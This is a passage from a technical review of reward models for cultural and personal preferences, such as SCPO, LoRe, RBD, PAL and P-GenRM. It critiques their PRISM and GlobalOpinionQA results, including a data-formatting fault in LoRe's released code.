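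Most of the gain on the OpenAssistant model comes from plain tuning, which adds 3.6 points to the global model's accuracy. Tuned SCPO adds another 1.3. On Tülu 3, plain tuning adds only 0.3 points on average. It raises accuracy in New Zealand, Mexico and Canada, makes no difference in Chile, and lowers accuracy in South Africa, Australia and Israel. The best method for Tülu 3, weighting alone, is less than half a point ahead of the untuned model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but part of what the weaker OpenAssistant model learned from each country may have been ordinary answer quality, which Tülu 3 could already judge better than it could.

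The error bars understate the uncertainty. Oh and colleagues trained each version three times with the data in a different order, so the bars reflect variation from the data order but not from the choice of raters. They held out 15% of each country's PRISM participants for testing, which is roughly 8 to 13 people per country. The published percentages imply that the Mexican test set has 122 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about four points even if the pairs are all independent. The paper's headline gain of up to seven points over plain tuning comes from this test set, where accuracy was 67.65% against 60.93%, a difference of about eight pairs.

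The way the settings were tuned also makes the reported results optimistic. Oh and colleagues tried thresholds $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and values of $\beta$ from 0.25 to 4, and the tuned version uses the best of each, $\tau = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1.1$. Both searches appear to have used the test pairs, and the paper describes no separate validation set. With default settings, SCPO beats plain tuning by 0.6 points on the OpenAssistant model. The paper also counts SCPO as better than plain tuning in six of the seven countries, but it does so by taking the best variant for each country, and the tuned version alone is better in five.

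A control with random filtering does support one part of the method, the selection of pairs. Oh and colleagues replaced the 58% of pairs that the tuned filter keeps with a random 58%, weighted in the same way. Average accuracy was 60.26% with the random pairs and 63.73% with the selected ones, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain. But weighting alone pushes models too far towards the global view, so a filter that pushes the other way could help without finding anything cultural. A more informative control would train the Chilean model on the pairs that the filter keeps for Canada. Oh and colleagues did not try this, test any country's model on another country's raters, or train a model on all seven countries' pairs. Training on all seven would show whether the gains come from the country or from PRISM as a whole.

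### GlobalOpinionQA

The largest improvement is on a different test, GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. On a question about the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba, 79% of Chileans approved, 8% disapproved and 13% did not know or refused to answer. In Mexico the shares were 54%, 24% and 22%. Oh and colleagues gave each option to the reward model as if it were a chatbot's answer and compared the scores with the country's shares. Their measure is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, so a perfect match scores 100%.

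| Country | Global model | SCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 83.04 | 92.57 |
| Australia | 82.10 | 81.76 |
| Mexico | 83.97 | 92.53 |
| Canada | 82.85 | 91.87 |
| Average | 82.99 | 89.68 |

A competing method, Group Preference Optimization, averaged 83.27. But the test covers only four countries, all ones where SCPO had already done well. South Africa is missing because GlobalOpinionQA has no data for it. Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because plain tuning had beaten SCPO there on PRISM, though for Israel this is true only with default settings.

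A model can also score higher on this measure by being less certain. On the Cuba question, a model that gives the three options equal shares scores 82% for Mexico, using logarithms to base 2. A model that correctly gives the most popular option the largest share, but sets it at 90% with 5% for each of the others, scores only 65%. Training that shrinks the gaps between the options' scores could therefore raise the result in any country without teaching the model anything about that country. The gains in Chile, Mexico and Canada are nearly equal, between 8.6 and 9.5 points, which would fit such a general effect. Comparing the Chilean model with Canadian answers would help to test this explanation.

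### Testing every adapter on every culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues ran that kind of comparison, but with language models that classify texts. They trained one LoRA adapter of rank 64 for each of ten cultures, defined by language and region. Spanish, for example, stood for Argentina and Mexico, and Arabic for Iraq and Jordan. The training data came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to topics such as family, religion and politics. They tested each adapter on all ten cultures, using 68,607 texts, most of them labelled for offensive language, hate speech or similar content. The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are offensive with the share of offensive texts that the model flags.

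The test produces a table $M$ in which $M_{i,j}$ is the score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s texts. To summarise it, Adilazuarda and colleagues propose a measure called C-DIST. It divides each culture's score with its own adapter by the best score that any adapter reached on that culture, then averages over the $n$ cultures:

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{M_{j,j}}{\max_i M_{i,j}}$$

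If the Arabic adapter scores 40 on Arabic texts and the best adapter scores 50, Arabic contributes 0.8. A C-DIST of 1.0 means that every culture's own adapter does at least as well on that culture's texts as any other adapter. A high value alone doesn't show that the adapters are distinct, because ten identical adapters would tie for best on every culture and also get 1.0.

With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a C-DIST of 0.76. Only two cultures, Chinese and Spanish, did best with their own adapter. The Spanish adapter was best for eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali, German and Turkish. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter scored 42% as high as the Spanish one, and on Bengali texts, the Bengali adapter was the worst of the ten. On average, a culture's own adapter ranked 5.2 out of 10, compared with an expected 5.5 for a randomly chosen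 adapter.

Part of the explanation may be that the adapters learned how to give a usable answer. Before training, the models often repeated the question or continued the text instead of answering. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, survey training cut such invalid answers from 20.1% to 14.7%, while average F1 rose from 23.8 to 27.2. Some of that gain therefore came from better instruction-following, which is unrelated to culture. In the instruction-tuned version, invalid answers fell from 21.2% to 10.8%, but F1 also fell, from 30.0 to 28.0. If the adapters mainly learned how to answer, the one that learned it best would do best almost everywhere, as the Spanish one did.

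The tests may also partly explain this result. Their labels come from 59 existing datasets, some only loosely connected to the culture they are meant to represent. The Arabic and Chinese tests include spam detection, for example, and the Korean test includes a general dataset of abusive Reddit posts, on which even a perfect Korean adapter would have no particular advantage. The experiment therefore shows that a higher score on a country's test need not come from that country's data, but it doesn't show that cultural adapters cannot work.

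On the instruction-tuned Llama, a single adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey data averaged 34.6, compared with 28.0 for the separate adapters, and beat every culture's own adapter except the Greek one. On the base model, the two approaches were almost equal, at 27.4 and 27.2. The combined adapter had more training data than any separate one, so its lead is further evidence of transfer, but the lead also means that the separate adapters had learned little that was useful only for their own culture.

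### Side effects on factual knowledge

An adapter for a culture should not change a model's answers to biology or mathematics questions. Adilazuarda and colleagues checked this with MMLU, a standard test of factual knowledge. The base model scored 35.1 without an adapter. With the adapters it averaged 33.6, but the Turkish adapter reduced the score to 19.7 and the Bengali one raised it to 48.7. The instruction-tuned model's score fell from 45.4 to an average of 42.8, ranging from 40.1 to 46.1. Translating the survey questions into each culture's language also changed the results. On the base model, the Portuguese adapter's score dropped from 46.4 to 28.8, and the German adapter's rose from 33.6 to 39.7.

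These swings are far too large to reflect cultural differences. In a reward model, a similar side effect could make two countries' adapters score answers to a factual question differently even when their raters agree, and a developer could mistake the difference for a cultural one. Testing each country's adapter on pairs where only one answer is factually correct would reveal this, since all the adapters should rank those pairs the same way.

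### What richer cultural data changed

A survey records what people say they value, which may be a poor guide to what they find offensive. Adilazuarda and colleagues therefore added two sources to the survey data: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd, a dataset of short scenarios about everyday etiquette, such as whether a guest behaved acceptably by asking how long to stay. The table shows C-DIST, average F1 on the cultural tests and the MMLU score for three instruction-tuned models.

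| Model and training data | C-DIST | Cultural F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
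| Qwen2.5-7B, survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, survey, NormAd and Wikipedia | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

NormAd clearly helped Llama but changed the other two models' cultural scores by less than a point. Adding Wikipedia as well brought C-DIST back down to the survey-only level or below in all three models. When trained on NormAd without the survey data, the Llama adapters gave invalid answers to 72% of the MMLU questions and the Gemma adapters to 83%, probably because the scenarios had replaced the survey's multiple-choice format in the training data.

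The full results for individual adapters cast doubt on Adilazuarda and colleagues' interpretation of Llama's rise from 0.76 to 0.89 as a large gain in cultural distinctiveness. With NormAd, only the Spanish adapter was the best on its own culture, down from two adapters before. The average rank of a culture's own adapter improved from 5.2 to about 4.7, which could still be due to chance with ten cultures. Adapters improved from an average of 0.76 of the best score to 0.88 on their own cultures, and from 0.72 to 0.80 on other cultures, so about two-thirds of the improvement appeared even when the adapter and the culture did not match.

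The amount of data also varied widely. NormAd supplied 239 examples for Arabic and 234 for Spanish, but only 27 for Korean, and the Korean adapter ranked eighth out of ten on Korean texts. Adilazuarda and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect how much data was available for each culture.

### CultureSPA has no reward heads

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a third system, CultureSPA, which fine-tunes a language model on its own answers to survey questions. It covers 18 countries, and all its prompts are in English. It has no reward model and uses no reinforcement learning, so it is not direct evidence for per-culture reward heads. A November 2025 survey of alignment methods wrongly lists it as having such heads and training them with reinforcement learning in 18 or more languages.

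Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model, writes 13,000 questions similar to 260 from the World Values Survey, and 153 of them fail a quality check. The model then answers each question 19 times, once without a persona and once as a person from each of the 18 countries. If its answer as a Kenyan, for example, differs from its answer without a persona, the question and the answer it gave as a Kenyan go into the training data. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA then trains the model to reproduce the answers in the resulting 62,127 examples.

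Like SCPO's filter, the selection step keeps only cases where a country's view differs from a default. But in SCPO a person from the country made the choice, while in CultureSPA the same model supplies both the default answer and the country's. Xu and colleagues argue that answers which change with the country are more likely to be accurate about it, while unchanged answers are more likely to reflect the model's biases. In their comparison, training on changed answers worked best, and training on unchanged ones made the model worse at matching people in Asia and Africa. The training data is still limited to what the model had already learned about Kenyans, including any stereotypes.

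Xu and colleagues scored each version by how closely its answers matched the most common answer in each country, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Because the target is a single answer per question, the score does not measure disagreement within a country. Prompting the original model with the country's name averaged 66.22. One joint CultureSPA model for all 18 countries averaged 67.29, and separate models for each country averaged 66.75. The joint model scored higher than prompting in 14 countries and slightly lower in Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand.

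Adding a small amount of real data to the prompt had about the same effect as this training. Xu and colleagues gave the untrained model five similar survey questions with the country's actual answers, and the average was 67.33. The match improved by 5.5 points for China and 7.2 for Thailand but worsened by 5.3 for the United States.

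## How can a few shared reward heads serve many groups?

Countries can share a small set of reward heads instead of each having its own. LoRe, a design by Bose and colleagues, trains such a set, called a shared basis, on everyone's labels. Each person then gets a short list of weights that sets how much each head counts. Because only the weights are personal, adding a new person should take far fewer labels than training a separate head or adapter.

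### How LoRe fits heads and weights

LoRe starts from a pretrained reward model and freezes its backbone, which represents each prompt and answer as 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$. The $K$ shared heads $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the rows of a matrix $A$, and user $u$ has weights $w_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot A\,e(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\big(a_k\cdot e(x,y)\big), \qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_{u,k}=1$$

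The user's reward is a weighted average of the heads' scores. The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will like from a few dimensions of taste that all users share.

LoRe first fits the heads and everyone's weights together. Write $\Delta_{uj}$ for the representation of the answer that user $u$ chose in pair $j$ minus that of the rejected one. With $n_u$ pairs from each user, the loss is

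$$\sum_{u}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u} -\log\sigma\big(w_u\cdot A\,\Delta_{uj}\big)$$

For a new user, LoRe keeps $A$ fixed and learns only that user's weights, using the same loss. Bose and colleagues choose $K$ by trying values from 2 to 50 on held-out data.

Fitting the heads and weights jointly is hard because the loss multiplies them together, which creates many local minima, so the result can depend on the starting values. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, propose nearly the same model and start it from a singular value decomposition of the users' choices, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few dimensions. Fitting a newcomer is much easier because, with the heads fixed, it is ordinary logistic regression, where every local minimum is a global minimum. Shenfeld and colleagues also need fewer labels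 because they ask each newcomer about the pair of answers for which the current weights are most uncertain.

### A worked example with two heads

Suppose two heads score answer 1 as (2, 0) and answer 2 as (0, 1.5). Answer 3 has the qualities of both answers and scores (2, 1.5). The table shows the rewards for three groups.

| Group's weights | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
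| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Answer 1 scores higher than answer 2 with weights of (0.8, 0.2). Answer 2 scores higher when the first weight falls below about 0.43, as it does with weights of (0.2, 0.8).

The group with weights (−0.5, 0.5) dislikes the quality that the first head measures, but LoRe doesn't allow negative weights. LoRe can still rank answer 2 above answer 1 for this group by using weights (0, 1), which ignore the first head. But the group also prefers answer 2 to answer 3. Under LoRe, answer 3 leads answer 2 by twice the first weight, and since that weight can't be negative, LoRe can at best score the two equally.

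Adding a third head with the first head's scores negated (−2, 0 and −2) solves the problem, because weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5) then reproduce the last row of the table exactly. LoRe can learn such a head from the labels, but the head uses one of the $K$ places.

### When the users are countries

LoRe assumes that each user's taste is a mixture of a few common tastes. Its formulas stay the same when "user" is replaced with "country", but they then also assume that one mixture describes everyone who lives in a country.

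Suppose that half of a country's raters have weights (0.8, 0.2) and the other half (0.2, 0.8). The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the first half will favour answer 1 in 79% of choices and the second half in 31%, or 55% overall. The single set of country weights that best fits these choices is about (0.48, 0.52), which gives answer 1 a lead of 0.2. This repeats the pooled model's error inside one country, because answer 1 is ranked first for everybody, including the half that usually chooses the other answer.

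There are also far fewer countries than users. Bose and colleagues fit their heads to hundreds of PRISM participants at once. With eight heads and only the seven PRISM countries that Oh and colleagues use, each country could have its own head without having to share. The model would have 32,824 weights, more than the 28,672 in seven separate heads. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, warn that a model with too many shared features can turn into a collection of independent reward models. A developer could avoid this by learning the heads from individual raters and then fitting one set of weights per country, but Bose and colleagues did not test that.

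Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound that shows why the number of groups matters. For a given model, it limits the gap between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new people from the same population. With $m$ raters, $n$ labels from each, and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

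$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies among one rater's pairs, and $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Collecting more labels from each rater shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. If the "raters" are seven countries, $m$ stays at 7 however many labels each country supplies, so heads that fit those seven well could still fail in an eighth. The bound also assumes a random sample of raters, but PRISM's countries are not a random sample of the world's countries.

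### Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights

Eldagla and colleagues removed LoRe's constraint in Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). They split each user's weights into a term $\bar{w}$ that everyone shares and a personal deviation $\delta_u$, either of which can be negative:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)\cdot V(\bar{w}+\delta_u)$$

The columns of $V$ are the shared heads. If the common weights in the example were (0.5, 0.5), the group that dislikes the first quality would have a deviation of (−1, 0). A newcomer with no labels has a deviation of zero and gets the common reward.

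To test the effect of signs, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some concepts and disliked others. The users all judged answers from the same pool of 1,200 and disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. With a single shared head, RBD reached an accuracy of 0.89, while LoRe reached 0.51, about chance, because its only weight has to be 1 and every user therefore gets the same model. With two heads, LoRe also reached 0.89, because one head could be the opposite of the other.

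In this test, allowing negative weights helped about as much as adding one head. The test may overstate this benefit. If one head can predict 89% of choices, the artificial users probably differ mostly along a single dimension, where a negative weight helps most. RBD was better at predicting choices than at telling users apart, since it matched only about half of the artificial users to their own reward direction. On data from real people, the deviations did not reliably improve accuracy.

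RBD's training loss includes penalties that keep the common term and the deviations small:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar{w}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_\delta}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$$

The penalty on deviation is the same for each of the $N$ users, but each user's data is weighted by the number of labels they gave. If the users were countries, a country with a tenth of the average number of labels would be pulled towards the common reward ten times as strongly, relative to its data, as an average one. This protects against fitting noise in that country's labels, but it also keeps its scores close to those of the countries that supplied most of the labels.

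### Why a single head has no fixed meaning

Different heads and weights can produce the same rewards, so the labels are not enough to show that a head measures a quality such as politeness, or that its weight is how much a country values that quality. In the example, we can replace the two heads with their sum and their difference. Answer 1 then scores (2, 2) and answer 2 scores (1.5, −1.5). The group with weights (0.8, 0.2) gets new weights of (0.5, 0.3), and the group with (0.2, 0.8) gets (0.5, −0.3). The rewards are still 1.6 and 0.3 for the first group and 0.4 and 1.2 for the second. But both groups now give the first head the same weight, although their original weights differed on both heads.

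The same is true of any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $R$:

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = Vw_u$$

Training depends only on the product $Vw_u$, the single head formed by the weighted sum of the shared heads. The labels can determine that product, but not the shared heads (the columns of $V$) or their weights separately. It would therefore mean nothing if Chile gave head 3 twice the weight that Canada does, but it would be meaningful to compare the two countries' summed heads or their scores for particular answers.

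LoRe's constraint narrows this ambiguity but does not eliminate it, although Eldagla and colleagues present the ambiguity as a drawback of removing the constraint. LoRe could replace the example's two heads with two mixtures of them, one in the proportions 0.8 to 0.2 and the other 0.2 to 0.8. The two groups would then have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which LoRe allows, and their rewards would stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which fixes the scale of the heads but still lets them rotate.

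Even a summed head's direction can be hard to estimate. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the common direction $V\bar{w}$ separately to two halves of their Community Alignment users. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. Real answers probably differ very little along many of the 4,096 dimensions, so two quite different directions can rank them almost identically. It is therefore safer to compare scores than directions.

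### Reward features change the backbone

Barreto and colleagues use the same weighted sum, with weights that can be positive or negative, but they also train the backbone. They replace a small language model's final layer with one that has $d$ outputs, called reward features, and train the whole network on labels that identify the rater. A new rater then needs only $d$ weights.

This could help where a frozen backbone has lost a distinction that matters to one group. Barreto and colleagues tested it with artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. With 32 reward features and ten labels from each new rater, the model predicted about 70% of choices. Refitting the final layer of a pooled model for each new rater was no more accurate than leaving the model unadapted. They conclude that a pooled model's features miss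 what people disagree about. But the final layer has far more than 32 weights to fit from ten labels, which could also explain the failure.

### Prototype users in PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture of preference. In one version, PAL-A, each user has an ideal point, and an answer scores higher the closer it comes to that point:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(e(x,y)) - f(Pw_u)\rVert^2$$

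The columns of $P$ are $K$ prototype points, $f$ is a small network that all users share, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as in LoRe. A new user with no labels can start from the average of the existing users.

Suppose $f$ measures formality and the prototypes lie at 1 and 5. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) put the ideal at 3, so the user prefers a moderately formal answer to either extreme. A single linear head for formality can't represent this preference, since it always favours one extreme. PAL-A also doesn't need negative weights here, because someone who dislikes formality has an ideal point at 1. But it can't represent someone who is indifferent to formality, because every ideal point penalises answers far from it.

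The other version, PAL-B, lets each prototype depend on the prompt, so it can represent a person who wants formal business letters but casual travel advice. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is mathematically a special case of LoRe's weighted sum. In both methods, the weights stay the same for every prompt, so if a country's raters resemble one prototype on religion and another on work, neither can capture this unless a single prototype or head happens to combine those tastes.

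### Heads for named qualities

In an earlier approach, developers choose in advance what each head should measure. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which adds a linear layer to a frozen reward-model backbone and trains it by regression to predict ratings of separate qualities, such as helpfulness. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting reward models, ArmoRM covers 19 of these qualities, and a gate sets their weights based on the prompt. Two groups that ask the same question get the same weights, so a developer would have to add weights for each group to use ArmoRM across cultures.

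The ratings give each head a fixed meaning, which a head in LoRe or RBD lacks, but they also tie the head to its raters' idea of the quality. If people in two countries disagree about what makes an answer helpful, changing the weight on helpfulness won't resolve the disagreement. Chen and colleagues object to designer-chosen axes, arguing that human preferences are more complex.

A network can also represent two differently named concepts in nearly the same way. Eldagla and colleagues computed directions for 11 named concepts from pairs of answers written to differ in one concept at a time. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and all 11 together covered the equivalent of about 3.5 independent directions. Fitted weights on reward heads for two such similar concepts would be unreliable, because a higher weight on one can make up for a lower weight on the other.

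Learned and named heads can be combined. Barreto and colleagues suggest supplementing the learned features with hand-made ones for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a prompted language model instead of trained heads to score each answer on named attributes, then choose the answer closest to a target profile. Adding a new group to that system requires no training, but someone has to write the group's profile.

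### What a new group has to supply

| Design | Fitted from the new group's labels | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | $K$ non-negative weights that sum to 1 | A dislike of what a head measures, unless another head offsets it |
| RBD | $K$ deviations of either sign | A preference that no combination of the shared heads expresses |
| Reward features | $d$ weights of either sign | A preference that no combination of the learned features expresses |
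| PAL-A | $K$ non-negative weights that sum to 1 | Indifference to a quality that affects the distance |
| PAL-B | $K$ non-negative weights that sum to 1 | Different mixtures of prototypes for different topics |
| Named heads with group weights | One weight per quality, 19 for ArmoRM | A quality outside the list, or another understanding of one on it |

When a newcomer has provided few labels, many sets of weights fit their choices about equally well, but these designs normally return only one. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticise this and the fitting of each newcomer in isolation in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They train an encoder on many users that turns a newcomer's comparisons into a probability distribution over preferences, with no further fitting. The distribution narrows as the newcomer makes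 more comparisons, and its distance from each of $K$ shared distributions determines the weights. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so representing a dislike still requires a head that rewards the opposite.

During training, their method also makes predictions less confident when the heads disagree. If $\mu$ is the weighted average of the heads' score gaps and $s^2$ their weighted variance, the model uses a gap of

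$$\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}$$

In the example, the heads' gaps between answers 1 and 2 are 2 and −1.5. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), $\mu$ is 1.3 and $s^2$ is 1.96, so the gap shrinks to 0.98 and the predicted probability of choosing answer 1 falls from 79% to 73%. Because $s^2$ measures disagreement between the heads and not uncertainty about the weights, a country whose mixed preferences are well established from thousands of labels would have its gap reduced just as much as a country with the same weights and only ten labels.

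## How accurate are these models for groups with few labels?

LoRe has the highest published accuracy for people with few labels. Bose and colleagues split 1,286 PRISM participants in half. LoRe learned its shared heads from the first half, then fitted weights for each person in the second half from about four of that person's labelled examples. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on pairs not used in training. One competing method, variational preference learning (VPL), uses an encoder to turn a user's labelled pairs into a list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input.

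| Reward model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| Pooled, tuned on PRISM | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 |

If the last row is right, four examples from a new user raise accuracy ten points above the pooled model's. But PAL was almost 12 points less accurate for new users than for known ones, while LoRe was just as accurate for both. Four choices between two answers also provide little information about a person, since they can distinguish at most 16 types of people.

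### A formatting fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose and colleagues had released and found that its data preparation stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. As a result, rejected answers reached the backbone wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A reward head could rank almost every pair correctly by giving a low score to any answer in brackets, without learning anything about preferences. Testing did not expose the problem, because the held-out pairs had the same brackets.

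LoRe's accuracy was about 0.98 with a fault that left the two answers formatted differently. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 0.59, level with the untuned reward model. They also corrected a second error, in which the code used part of an internal layer instead of the pretrained reward head.

The 0.98 comes from this rerun, whereas the published result is 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues report that Bose and colleagues, in private correspondence, attributed the gap between the published and corrected accuracies to the formatting fault. The workshop page for the LoRe paper lists no correction.

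The fault would explain why LoRe did as well on new users as on known ones in the published table, because the brackets mark the rejected answer for everyone. But the pooled model in that table reached only 61.0%, even though it was also a linear head on the same frozen backbone and could have used the brackets just as easily. A fault that produces 0.98 therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the 71.0% is not reliable evidence until someone reproduces it on clean data.

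Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 20 known raters and 20 new ones who supplied 50 labels each. When each known rater supplied 100 labels, LoRe was 66.2% accurate for the new raters, compared with 64.9% for PAL and 60.0% for the pooled model. With 150 labels per known rater, LoRe reached 66.7%, PAL 63.8% and the pooled model 64.3%. LoRe's lead over the pooled model therefore shrank from 6.2 percentage points to 2.4, and PAL fell slightly behind the pooled model. Chen and colleagues had reported a much larger advantage for PAL on Reddit summaries, finding it 36% more accurate for new users than the previous best method. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the Reddit experiment, so it is unclear whether the fault affected it.

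LoRe's third test used simulated users. For the most diverse new users, LoRe reached 93.3% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the pooled model. But Bose and colleagues created these users as weighted averages of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The test therefore shows that LoRe works when its assumption is true.

### Personal weights on corrected data

Eldagla and colleagues then compared LoRe with their own method, RBD, on 200 Community Alignment users. The untuned reward model was 64.0% accurate. On average, RBD was 3.0 points more accurate than that, and LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe had memorised its training data, ranking 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only about 61% of the test pairs. With a single head, which leaves little room to memorise, LoRe was only 0.4 points below the untuned model.

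RBD's gain came entirely from the part of the reward that everyone shares. When Eldagla and colleagues set every personal deviation to zero, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The deviations also produced no gain when the penalty on them was removed, so the penalty was not suppressing a useful signal. They did not help even the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

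The next test is closer to what happens when a small group joins an existing system. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared heads and common weights on 140 users, froze them, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 new users. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pairs from each new user | Common reward only | With personal deviation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
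| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The untuned model scored 63.8% for these users, so training on other people's labels raised accuracy by nearly three points, and adding their own labels brought no further gain. The drop in accuracy with five pairs is about the size of its error, so personal weights may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

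The results on PRISM were similar. The common reward was 63.3% accurate, compared with 59.0% for the untuned model. A person's own fitted reward predicted their choices no better than one fitted to another user chosen at random.

These are averages over many people, so they can hide a benefit to a small group. If one user in twenty gained four points and nobody else changed, the Community Alignment average would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

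### Planted disagreement in PRISM

A method may find no personal preferences because it can't detect them. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial disagreement in PRISM's data. In the backbone's representations of real answer pairs, they removed any existing preference along one direction and added a new one, with opposite signs for two groups of users. Each user had 15 pairs, about as many as a typical PRISM participant has in the test set.

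Accuracy was 54% without the planted signal and 83% with it. Each user's own direction predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single direction fitted to everyone. So fifteen pairs per person are enough for RBD to detect a strong disagreement of this kind. Because the control used two opposed groups, it also suggests that PRISM's participants do not form two large groups with strong and opposite tastes, at least along directions that the backbone represents.

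The planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, which is probably far stronger than most cultural differences. It also lay along a single direction and applied to every prompt, so the control does not cover tastes that change with the topic. Eldagla and colleagues say that the control does not rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences, and that their results concern what RBD can recover with one backbone and the available labels.

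### Group Preference Optimization, VPL and newer methods

Two other teams compared personalised reward models with pooled ones on PRISM. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from participants with at least five pairs, keeping only prompts that seemed to invite personal answers and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark. Both teams tested Group Preference Optimization (GPO), among other methods. GPO trains a separate network to predict a group's or user's remaining choices from a few known ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on PRISM with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

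| Reward model | Ryan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPO | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Pooled | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| P-GenRM | not tested | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring | not tested | 68.1 |

The pooled model beat all three older methods by at least five points in both studies. The pooled models trained on the full, unfiltered data, which gave them more examples than the benchmark's filtered pairs, so the gap does not show that personalisation itself lowers accuracy by five points. Still, a developer with the same data would have got better accuracy by ignoring who gave each label than by using any of these three methods.

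*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes cases in which VPL fails because its encoder gives all users nearly the same numbers and the reward model learns to ignore them. The model can predict most choices from the prompt and answer alone, so training does little to make it use a noisy description of the user. VPL then behaves like a pooled model. That would fit Bose and colleagues' finding that VPL barely improved when new users supplied more examples.

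P-GenRM is the main exception to these negative results. This language model reads a person's past choices, writes a description of what that person wants and a set of weighted scoring criteria, and then scores the answers. With one scoring pass, it beat the pooled model by about two points. Averaging 16 scores based on the person's own history and 8 based on similar users' histories raised its lead to almost five points. Scores based only on the histories of eight similar users were 57.7% accurate, so those histories were a poor substitute for the person's own. The main comparison doesn't include a version of P-GenRM trained without user histories, so part of its gain over the pooled model may come from writing out criteria before scoring.

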